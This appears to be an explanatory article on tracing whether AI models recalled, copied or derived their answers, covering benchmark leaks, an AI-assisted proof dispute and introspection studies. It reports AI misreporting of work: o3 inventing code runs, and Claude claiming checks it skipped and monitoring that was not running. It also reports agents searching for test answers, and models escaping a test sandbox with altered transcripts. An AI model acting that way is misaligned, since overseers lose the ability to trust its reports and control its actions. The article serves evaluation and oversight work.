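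Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without GPT-5, a set of checks that meets the bound exactly. They thought they had a complete new result, half of it from an AI. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier in a short paper, *Graph-Codes*. Alon's construction differed from theirs, but they report that GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was "exactly the same" as his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the correct answer and named Alon's theorem.

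They conclude that GPT-5 appears to have reproduced Alon's proof without realizing its source. The match and the later citation support this, but the failed attempts are harder to explain if the model had firmly memorized the theorem. It first argued for the wrong answer, and in some other attempts it set up the right equations but got a slightly weaker bound. Chevalley–Warning is also a natural tool for a problem that has been reduced to a set of quadratic equations. Perhaps the model had retained part of Alon's argument and could reproduce it only with prompting from the conversation. The account doesn't say whether GPT-5 Pro recalled the paper or found it on the web.

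When someone is checking a proof, it is worth prompting a model separately to look for earlier solutions. Alon's name never appeared while GPT-5 was solving the problem, but it did when GPT-5 Pro was asked about existing work. Such a query takes minutes, and here it would have spared two experts an embarrassing discovery.

### Borrowed methods in AI-written research

Outside mathematics, an earlier solution is often a method, and renaming its parts can disguise it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to examine 50 AI-generated research documents. The researchers generated 36 of these, all proposals, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on twelve topics that the experts knew well. The other 14 were showcase examples from earlier projects: four proposals from a study of AI-generated ideas and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist.

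In that earlier study of ideas, experts had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that corresponds part by part to one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant that a significant portion combined two or three earlier works. The researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the suspected sources' authors to ask whether they agreed.

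The source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Another six were unconfirmed because the authors couldn't be reached, and including them raises the share to 36%. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 showcase examples, which their creators had presumably picked to impress. One of the five, a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched the method of a 2023 paper piece by piece but renamed the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

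People told to find plagiarism may find too much of it, as Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge. Going by their published counts, source authors seem to have judged 18 accusations and lowered the scores of six to 3 or less, so about one in three was not upheld. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some cases.

The study also can't show whether the model recalled a borrowed method or copied it from the prompt. The software that generated the proposals first retrieved papers on the topic and used them to produce ideas, so the prompt may have included the method's uncredited source.

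Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and measured how often two models detected the plagiarism under three conditions:

| What the detecting model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and the model's own knowledge | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |

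The models usually recognized the source when they were given it, so the hard part is finding it. GPT-4o probably did better from its own knowledge because it had written the disguised versions. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar detected no plagiarism in a subset of 36 proposals. All the proposals in the test were plagiarized, so it could not measure false alarms. The test was also easier than real cases because each disguised proposal came from a single paper.

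These rates help in judging a failed search. Suppose an expert thinks an earlier source is as likely to exist as not, and uses a search that would find an existing one 68.5% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a source exists falls from 50% to about 24%, which is useful evidence of novelty but far from enough to establish it. The detectors in the study are now old, and a current model with a good index would probably do better. Searching in several independent ways also helps, unless the searches all miss the same obscure remark.

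### Results for which nobody has found a source

For some problems solved by AI, much more thorough searches have found no earlier solution. Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by an AI system without human help. It asks how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof system from the company Harmonic, proved that the gap can grow in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.

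*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), which rewrites the computer-checked proof for human readers, has a section on where the ideas might have come from. One participant in the site's forum searched the literature, and Tao found further papers. They turned up closely related work, including another problem by Erdős and a paper by Carl Pomerance, but no earlier solution.

Erdős's problem concerned the stricter condition that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! alone. Pomerance showed that for any fixed *k*, *n* + *k* divides a certain binomial coefficient for almost every *n*. The AI proof uses similar methods, but lets *k* grow with *n* and works with a more complicated divisor.

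The search is therefore evidence only against recall of a finished solution. Kevin Barreto, who operated the two systems, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human arguments. Feng and colleagues report the same about his AI solutions to problems 205, 401 and 729.

A search that finds no earlier solution is more convincing when specialists have already worked on the problem, because they would probably have known about one. In 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old without an advanced mathematics degree, obtained a solution to another Erdős problem by prompting GPT-5.4. According to Futurism, Tao said that everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard moves, which led them slightly wrong. The model instead used a well-known formula that nobody had thought to use there. The formula was surely in its training data, but apparently nobody had applied it to this problem in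 writing.

This reasoning is even stronger for famous problems. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Nine mathematicians then verified and explained the argument. In November, as Liu recounts, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, and released the proof in Lean. Generations of mathematicians had looked for a proof and would have noticed a published one, so Claude can't plausibly have recalled the whole proof, though it could have recalled many of the parts.

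Even specialists can search only the work they have access to. In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems, and Liu notes that researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A search of journals could not confirm or refute that. Checking it would require the researchers' dated drafts and evidence of whether the model or the people running it had access to them.

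Such results are still a minority. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October 2025, mostly through literature search.

### What a matching proof shows

Whoever proved a result first deserves the credit, however the model arrived at its own proof. Whether the model recalled the earlier proof is a separate question. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists originality and provenance under separate headings in its framework for assessing AI mathematics. A match between the two proofs is evidence of recall only if it is more probable when the model recalled the proof than when it derived one. For short proofs by standard methods, the difference in probability may be small.

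Problem 397 is a good example. Write C(*m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of such numbers, with no number used twice, are equal to each other. Aletheia found infinitely many equal products, beginning with

C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49)

GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same counterexample. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The test problem was available on a web forum, where one poster had called it "too easy".

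Recall would explain all of this, and the agreement between the two AI systems doesn't rule it out, since both could have trained on the same forum page. But derivation explains it nearly as well. A solver can derive the number 50 from the smaller numbers. C(3) × C(4) is 1,400 and C(2) × C(6) is 5,544, so the remaining pair must differ by a factor of 5,544/1,400, or 3.96. For consecutive numbers, C(*m*)/C(*m* − 1) is always 4 − 2/*m*, which equals 3.96 only when *m* is 50. The test's version was also meant for teenagers to solve in an exam.

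A proof can match a text that the model never had. For problem 935, Aletheia needed consecutive whole numbers in which every prime factor is repeated, such as 288 = 2⁵ × 3² and 289 = 17². It generated them from the equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1. Van Doorn had posted the same construction on the page for a related problem on November 20, 2025, after the training cutoff of Aletheia's underlying model, and the logs showed that the agent had not opened the page. Aletheia therefore can't have recalled or copied van Doorn's comment. It may still have recalled the idea from elsewhere, because generating such pairs from an equation of this kind is standard, and Feng and colleagues judged the whole argument to be at the level of a graduate exercise.

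A match is stronger evidence of recall when it includes details that the proof doesn't require, such as an unnecessary step, unusual notation or a mistake. Two people who solve the same problem independently may well use the same theorem, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same lemma.

Differences between a model's proof and an earlier one can also be evidence that the model didn't recall it. An older solution to problem 281 turned up in the literature after an AI solution was announced, but Feng and colleagues note that the two proofs are distinct and still list the AI's as an autonomous resolution. Bubeck and colleagues describe an experiment in which they gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a standard method for minimizing a function, and asked it to improve the main result. That version guaranteed a certain property for step sizes up to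 1/L, where L is a constant that depends on the function. The second version, already online, raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible. GPT-5 Pro proved 1.5/L by a different argument, and its reasoning traces contained no web search. If it had recalled or copied the second version, it would presumably have given the better limit.

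## Checking task records for a copied answer

A literature search can find an earlier solution, but it can't show how that solution got into the model's answer. If the model read the solution during the task, the task records can show that. To search the web or open a file, a model writes a request, and separate software carries it out and returns the result as text. That software can save every request and result. Training leaves no such record, so copying is much easier to establish than recall.

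The records have to come from the run that produced the answer. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that the makers of a test can't guarantee that no model will ever find its answers while taking it. Whether a model finds them depends on what it could reach, and did reach, during that run.

### Following the answer through the log

The check has three steps:

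1. List everything the model read, including the prompt, attached files, search results, opened pages and the output of commands.
2. Mark where the answer first appears in that material, and where the model first gives it.
3. Check whether the final answer names the source.

In the worksheet problem, suppose the model gives a number only after opening the answers file, which contains 400. It probably copied the answer, and if it says it used the last-digit argument to get there, that claim is probably false. If it had worked out 400 before opening the file, the file only confirmed the result. If it writes that the answers file gives 400 and that the last digits explain why, it has copied the answer but disclosed the source.

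A number like 400 can appear in a log by chance, so it is better to look for the question and the answer together. The reader should also look for the method, because a page that explains the last-digit argument for a different range of numbers would give the model most of the solution, but a search for "400" would miss it.

### Leaked answers on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions that a model must answer by searching the web. Taking answers from web pages is therefore expected, but it becomes a problem when a page contains leaked test material, because the model then skips the search that the test is meant to measure.

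In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 after improving the software that looks for copied answers. When a coordinating model divided the work among several search agents, 11 of the 1,266 answers came from leaked test material. The agents found nine of these through ordinary searches. In the other two cases, the model suspected that the question came from a test and searched for the test's answers.

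| Setup | Answers flagged | First score | What Anthropic did | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 (0.24%) | 83.97% | Marked all three wrong | 83.73% |
| Multiple agents | 11 (0.87%) | 86.81% | Removed the leaks and ran the 11 questions again; 8 answers were still correct | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by the same amount because each setup lost three answers, but the corrections are not equivalent. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, that score would have been 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have shrunk from 2.8 percentage points to 2.2. In the second run, the model could usually find the answer without the leak, so a log showing that a model copied an answer does not establish that it needed to.

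The rate may be higher with multiple agents because each one searches separately and any of them can come across a leak. But the counts are small, and the three single-agent cases include only those the earlier software missed. If it caught others, the true single-agent rate was above 0.24%.

Automated review of logs can miss cases even when people check its results. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sources of leaks, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and manually reviewed those the model flagged. Improved software later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. In its corrections, Anthropic doesn't say how many flagged answers on either test disclosed their source.

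### Agents that find the test online

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, first formally described this problem in 2025 and called it *search-time contamination*. They detected it by checking whether an agent's search had led to Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, including many public tests. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) used language models to help inspect the logs of 21,730 runs across nine models and nine tests. They found that some agents had searched Hugging Face for the test instead of solving the task. Neither finding establishes whether the agents disclosed in their answers what they had looked up.

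A visit to a site that hosts tests is only weak evidence of copying, because the page may not contain the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using six sets of medical questions. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, a search agent from Alibaba whose logs include every query, page and reasoning step. When its search results included addresses associated with tests or exam sites, the agent did better than on other questions in four of the sets but worse in the other two.

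Pages that contained both the question and its answer had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved such pages 769 times. Its current answer was correct 19% of the time when it found the page and 79% of the time one turn later. Part of that rise is an artifact, because the researchers counted a turn with no answer as wrong. But in their analysis of timing, the agent was still between 2.2 and 8.9 times as likely to reach the correct answer in any given turn after finding such a page.

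The agent found a leaked answer for about 24% of the MedMCQA questions but only about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, a newer set. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but they detected leaked answers for only three of those 149 questions. Copying those answers can therefore explain at most 2 percentage points of the increase.

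In one example, the agent opened a page on Chegg, a homework-help site, that gave the answer to its question, then dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. Sometimes a website listed the multiple-choice options in a different order from the question, and the agent chose a wrong option, presumably because it had copied the letter instead of the content. It corrected itself a turn or two later. If an agent's choice matches the website's lettering and not the question's, that is strong evidence of copying.

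The researchers used another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge whether a retrieved page contained the answer. On one set with human labels, it caught 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms, so such a tool will probably miss some leaks, perhaps one in six. On a larger set, people confirmed about 95% of the cases it flagged.

Commercial search agents often show their users much less. Gemini Deep Research, for example, returned its answer with a summary and a list of the web addresses it had visited. Wang and colleagues checked those pages for 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and found both the question and its answer for 60 of them. Gemini scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so it could evidently answer most of those 60 unaided. A list of addresses doesn't show whether the model opened a page before or after it settled on an answer.

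That list is at least a partial disclosure, since a reader can use it to find the leaked page, but it doesn't show that the page contains the answer to the exact question. The study measured leaks and accuracy but doesn't report how often the agents acknowledged a leak in their final answers.

### Fixes in a repository's history

A coding agent can find an answer without going online. Programmers usually keep a project in a *repository*, which stores the current code and a history of changes. In many tests, the agent must repair a bug that programmers fixed long ago, starting from the code as it was before the fix. If the test's makers forget to remove the later history, the original fix is still in the repository, and the agent can display it with a standard command.

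Angulo and colleagues list such histories among the places where a test environment can contain its own answers. They also cite a 2026 study in which agents with restricted access to later changes scored lower. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, warns that open access can let agents find the known fix, but says some tests should allow this because they measure how well an agent uses everything in a real codebase. Finding an existing fix helps an employer who wants a bug repaired, but it is poor evidence that the agent can repair a bug nobody has solved.

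Lower scores under restricted access are evidence that agents were using the later changes, but they don't show how often the agents disclosed this. An agent can submit a code change without saying where it came from, so a reviewer should check the log for commands that display the project's history or later versions of the affected file, then compare the submitted change with the original fix. If the two match closely and the log contains no such command, the agent may have recalled the fix from its training data.

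### When the log is not enough

Evaluators need a log even if they instruct the model not to look for answers. Angulo and colleagues exclude such instructions from their list of controls because the evaluator would have to trust the system under test to obey them.

A capable agent may also be able to change the log. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues report that the transcripts of those runs had been altered, and that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. They recommend monitoring the boundary of the environment separately. A record of network traffic, kept on a machine that the agent can't reach, could reveal a download that is missing from the transcript.

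### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Both the log and the training data matter in a dispute that began in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and whether they can break down was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On September 8, OpenAI released a proof that they can, by showing that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. A day earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out internal friction. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

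Buckmaster said the pair had put all their drafts into Codex. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he asked OpenAI employees whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. They told him the model did not look up user data, and he said he got no answer when he asked again about training. He also said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data (Popular AI, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, 2026). Later, in an interview for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had been tipped off to the pair's approach, citing "circumstantial evidence", and said the agents might have been the ones who knew.

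OpenAI denies this. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) acknowledges that the company started work on September 1 after hearing a rumor that two of the prize problems had been solved, and that it later connected the rumor to Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication and accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

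The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem* points out that denying anyone accessed specific user data does not rule out that such data contributed to training. A conversation may still contain a mathematician's work after their name is removed.

The allegation covers several possible routes, which would leave different records:

| Possible route | Provenance | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
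| The agents read the drafts during the run | Copying | Tool logs and the stored copy of the internet that the agents could read |
| Employees learned of the approach and put it into the prompts | Copying from the prompt | Every prompt, with its date, and the employees' messages about the project |
| The drafts, or data derived from them, entered the training data | Recall | The training data, and the dates and privacy settings of the pair's Codex sessions |
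| Both teams built on the same published work | No use of the pair's drafts | A comparison of both proofs with the earlier papers and the pair's dated drafts |

Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who, according to Scientific American, originally developed the approach of applying a force to the fluid. A general resemblance between the proofs is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's model used the drafts. A shared detail found in the drafts but not in the published literature would be much stronger evidence.

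OpenAI argues that the proofs differ significantly and that its agents solved a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the version that has one. But eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* relays a report that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI acknowledged that the methods used for Navier–Stokes were similar. Similar methods would be consistent with any of the four routes.

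The choice of problem is also weak evidence of a tip. OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents all four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which allow an outside force. If so, the agents needed no inside information to try a version with a force. The prompts would confirm this, and OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of them. But the opening prompts alone would not rule out a tip, because OpenAI also used Codex to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to others. An auditor would need to trace the decisive idea back through the later prompts and the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged on this problem.

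Later developments have not settled the matter. By September 22, NPR had reported a consensus among mathematicians that the proof is correct, but that does not show where it came from. OpenAI set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and share new results, not to investigate this one. In November, *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) still described the claims as plausible and denied by OpenAI.

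The training route is the hardest for outsiders to check. According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on content from personal Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. The pair's account type and settings would therefore show whether their sessions were eligible for training. Only OpenAI's records could show whether eligible sessions entered the training data, and in what form. The mathematician Andreas Thom has raised a similar question about an earlier OpenAI result and his private ChatGPT conversations. The Indian Express reports that an OpenAI researcher told him "that did not happen", but Thom says the reply did not settle whether the company had trained on his conversations.

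## Asking the model where the answer came from

The training records that could settle the Navier–Stokes dispute are private, as such records usually are. But anyone can ask the model where its answer came from, and the reply sometimes names a paper that nobody had thought to look for. Models also give false accounts of how they reached an answer, with no sign of doubt, so a reply is more useful for finding sources to check than as evidence.

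### What a model has to go on

A model that copied an answer can often report this, because the file or page is usually still in the conversation. If it recalled the answer, it has much less evidence of where it came from, since ordinary training keeps no record of sources. At best it can recall who published a result, or recognize that something is familiar.

A model's reported familiarity with a writer carries some information. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) had models rate their familiarity with writers from 0 to 3, then asked them to identify who wrote each text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right author for 1.3% to 4.2% of texts by writers they rated 0, and for 57.7% to 60.8% of texts by writers they rated 3. However, the ratings are of writers, not particular texts. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy,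 which suggests that they partly measure how well known the writer is.

No study appears to have asked models whether they have seen a particular problem before and scored the replies against known training data. Such a study is possible because two families of open models come with their complete pretraining data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used those data to test whether models find a sentence easier to predict if it occurred more often in training, and found no detectable effect between 1 and 1,000 copies. A model may therefore have learned a solution from a handful of web pages without retaining any sign that it saw the text before. But this test depends on exact wording, and a model might recognize a problem in some other way.

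Recognizing a subject can also lead a model to give a wrong answer. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy didn't write. The model normally declines such questions unless it recognizes the subject. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to make it respond, even though it didn't know the answer. A model asked for the source of a well-known problem could make the same mistake.

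### What training teaches a model to say

Training teaches a model to lay out solutions as derivations and, at a later stage, to talk about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that one first-person stock phrase typical of AI assistants occurs 2,664 times per billion tokens in a set of instruction data. In two large collections of general text, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens (Dolma) and never (the Pile). Phrases that deny having something mention "time" three to four times as often as "access" in general text, but "access" about seven to nine times as often as "time" in the later training data.

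If a model replies that it has no access to its training data, the reply is true, but it would probably be the same whether the model had recalled the answer or derived it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) calls a self-report *grounded* if it depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. An ungrounded report can be accurate, but it isn't evidence of where an answer came from.

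Training can make a model's account of how it reached an answer less accurate. Developers train models to produce answers that a grader rates highly, and the grader often doesn't see the reasoning behind them. Halstead and Westover consider a user who asks a model to reason in a prescribed way. If the model reaches the answer another way, it can report this or claim to have followed the instructions. A grader that sees only the output can't check the claim, so other things being equal it will rate the false claim higher.

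They argue that the false claim helps the model only when the prescribed reasoning would have led to the same answer. If the answer is wrong, the model loses less by reporting that it didn't do all the work. In one of their tests, OpenAI's o3-mini worked with code for finding prime factors, and it misdescribed its reasoning more often when a comment in the code revealed that the number was prime. A correctly recalled solution creates the same incentive, because actually deriving it would have given the same result.

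### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The earlier example of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 shows that a model can give a fluent but wrong account of how it did even a simple sum. When Anthropic researchers traced the computation in 2025, they found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum as near 92, while the other found the last digit using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

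The model's explanation nevertheless described carrying the 1, as taught in schools. According to the researchers, this happens because a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data but learns to add by a different process, which may not give it a way to describe how it adds.

Other models don't use the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices in a way that resembles moving the hands of a clock.

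Claude did derive 95, in the sense used here, because its two routes also work for other sums. It was right that it had derived the answer and wrong only about the method. The source of its description matters for provenance because the model would probably have given the same account of carrying the 1 if training had stored "36 + 59 = 95" as a single fact. One sum can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a convincing account of the steps doesn't establish that the model took them.

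### Words placed in a model's mouth

Some self-reports are at least partly grounded. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models can distinguish their own output from words that someone else inserted. In each trial, the model read a sentence and was asked for the word that came to mind, but the experimenter replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asked whether the model had meant to give that word or whether it was an accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

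The experimenter then repeated the trial, but added a pattern of internal activity representing bread while the model read the original sentence. The model could then accept "bread" as intentional and even invent a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, models denied intending the inserted word significantly less often when the experimenter added the matching pattern slightly past the middle of the network. Adding the pattern after the inserted word didn't have this effect. The model's reply therefore depended partly on what it had been about to write before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

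Such abilities are unreliable, even in the models that do best. In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their internal activity and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released models reported an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports moderate detection rates and no false positives.

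*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when someone has inserted or edited their earlier messages in a conversation. *Prefill awareness*, a summary by several of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), describes the ability as shallow and inconsistent across models and adds that models rarely mention such tampering unless asked.

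Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this introspection. *Introspection or entropy?*, which repeated the experiments on open models, accepts that models sometimes use their earlier internal state to decide whether an inserted reply was theirs, but argues that introspection requires more than that. For provenance, the label matters less than what the models are detecting. In the experiment with inserted words, they appear to check whether a word fits what they were about to write. A memorized solution fits very well, because memorization makes its wording so probable. A model that relied on this check would therefore accept a recalled proof as its own. Models can disown inserted words, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they can tell recall from derivation.

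### Invented accounts of work

A model sometimes describes work it never did. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In some conversations it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned its results, it tended to defend the story or blame a copying mistake. If a model says a number came from a program it never ran, the number must have come from somewhere else, such as memory, a guess or an unwritten calculation.

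Transluce suggested that o3 may have had no way to check its own account of how it got an answer. The system discarded the model's private reasoning after each reply, so the model could no longer read it when a user asked about it later. The model may also have been imitating people. It told another user that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, though it had read them in 36 seconds. A person given the same task could have said this truthfully, and the model had nothing obvious to gain by lying about it.

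Newer models still do this occasionally. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), Anthropic describes a researcher who asked Claude which model had written the transcripts in a dataset. Claude first said Haiku 4.5. When the researcher asked where it had seen that, Claude admitted that its only source was one line in a colleague's notes. The researcher then had it check the record of the original run.

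Claude passed this job to a second copy of itself. The copy couldn't resolve the question, guessed Opus 4.7, and attached a caveat. Claude wrote in its private reasoning that it would check the most important facts itself, but it checked only minor ones. It then told the researcher that the model was Opus 4.7, left out the caveat, and added "I verified this myself". The colleague who had made the dataset later confirmed that the first answer, Haiku 4.5, was correct.

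Claude was truthful about its source when the researcher asked where it had seen a particular claim, and the source was available in the session. But its unprompted claim to have done a check was wrong. The session log alone showed this, because it contained the copy's caveat and no adequate check.

In another case from the same system card, Claude repeatedly reported that it was monitoring code changes for errors when nothing was running. The user kept finding errors it should have caught, and finally asked whether it was monitoring the changes. Claude replied, "Honestly — no." The admission was true, but it added little to what the user had already found.

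Staff flagged such cases by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions, so we can't use them to estimate how often models invent work. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is markedly more honest than earlier models in this kind of task, and in particular much less likely to leave flaws in its own code unreported.

### Training models to cite their sources

Developers could give models some of the missing information about sources. Khalifa and colleagues taught a model to cite the identifiers of invented biographies and found that it predicted text nearly as well as one with standard training. The results depended heavily on adding variants of the documents to the training data.

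Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried a similar approach on real text, including Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers. They trained existing models further, both to give the facts in a source and to name the source of a fact. On two small models, Qwen-2.5 3B and 7B, this improved citation precision on every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points over a simpler method. Precision was still rising when the augmented data reached 16 times the size of the original text.

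Neither study covers the much larger models that produced the disputed proofs. Even a correct citation would not show that a model recalled a proof, because a model that derived it might cite a paper containing the same argument. The citation would still give the reader a document to compare with the proof, which a model with ordinary training can't reliably supply.

### Same conversation or a fresh one

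The best way to ask depends on what the reader suspects:

| Where to ask | A suitable question | What it can uncover | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation, right after the answer | Which files, pages or messages here contain this answer? | Copying | The model stands by the account it has already given |
| In a fresh conversation, with only the problem | Have you seen this problem before, and where? | Recognition of the problem | The model guesses, or agrees because the question suggests it |
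| In a fresh conversation, with the problem or the result | What is the closest published result, and who proved it? | An earlier publication | The model invents a reference |

To check whether a model copied an answer, it is better to ask in the same conversation, because Afendulev and colleagues found a trace of the source in models' temporary memory, which holds the processed form of the conversation so far. In their experiment, a model read a one-sentence document and answered a question, such as the capital of France. The researchers then altered that memory before asking where the answer came from. Removing or replacing the memory of the document never changed the reply. But when they replaced the memory of the question and answer with the one from a run with a different document, every reply changed to match that other run, even though the question and answer had the same wording in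 both runs.

If someone pastes the answer into a new conversation, the model no longer has the material it originally read or the trace from the first run. It can then judge only whether the answer resembles something it learned in training.

In most conditions of this experiment, the models gave both the expected answer and the expected source in 92% to 100% of runs. These results are encouraging, but the documents were one sentence long and the facts were simple. The expected source was "the document" even when the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, which the models already knew. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that the document contained the answer.

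The timing of the question also matters. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models pairs of words in which either the user or the model supplied the second word. When asked about the source immediately, the models recognized their own words every time, since the word came just before the question. When asked after a block of pairs, they were correct for 48% of their own words and 66% of the user's (guessing would give 50%). Their confidence in the delayed test didn't predict whether they were right. The models were older and mostly small, and recognizing a single word is easier to test than tracing a proof, but the result is a reason to ask a model about the source of an answer soon after it responds.

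To check for recall, it is better to ask the model for the closest published result than to ask whether it remembered the answer. The model may have no record of how it produced the answer, but it may well have learned the published result in training. When researchers asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation what it knew about clique-avoiding codes, it named Alon's theorem. To test what the model remembers, the reader should use the same version of the model with web search turned off. Leaving search on is better if the only aim is to find out whether the result is new. In either case the reader has to look up the reference, since GPT-5 had also invented a forum question about the same problem.

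The wording of the prompt can change the reply dramatically. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, even though its internal activity showed clear signs of detecting it. Those signs faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. It is therefore worth telling a model that models sometimes reproduce published solutions without noticing, and that it is acceptable to answer either "derived" or "recalled".

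Anthropic has also tested ways to get the truth from models that generate statements they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and further training on examples that discourage deception were among the most effective. But these methods make a model truthful only to the best of its knowledge, so they can't reveal that it learned a proof if it has no record of having learned it.

### What a confession and a denial are worth

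The value of a reply as evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the reply is if the model recalled the answer than if it derived it. Nobody has measured this ratio for questions about recall, but the experiment with injected thoughts can illustrate it. The best models detected about 20% of the injections and made no false detections in 100 trials, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

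Suppose admissions of recall were that reliable, and a reader initially thinks recall and derivation equally likely. An admission would be at least about seven times as probable after recall as after derivation, so it would raise the probability of recall from 50% to at least 87%. A denial would lower it only from 50% to about 45%, because the model would also deny recall in 80% of the cases where it had recalled the answer.

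Real confessions are probably less reliable, since a model may confess to please a user who sounds suspicious. In the mislabeled dataset case, Claude said "I was wrong" about its original answer, which was right. If a model admitted recall after 20% of recalled answers and 15% of derived ones, a confession would raise a 50% probability of recall to only 57%.

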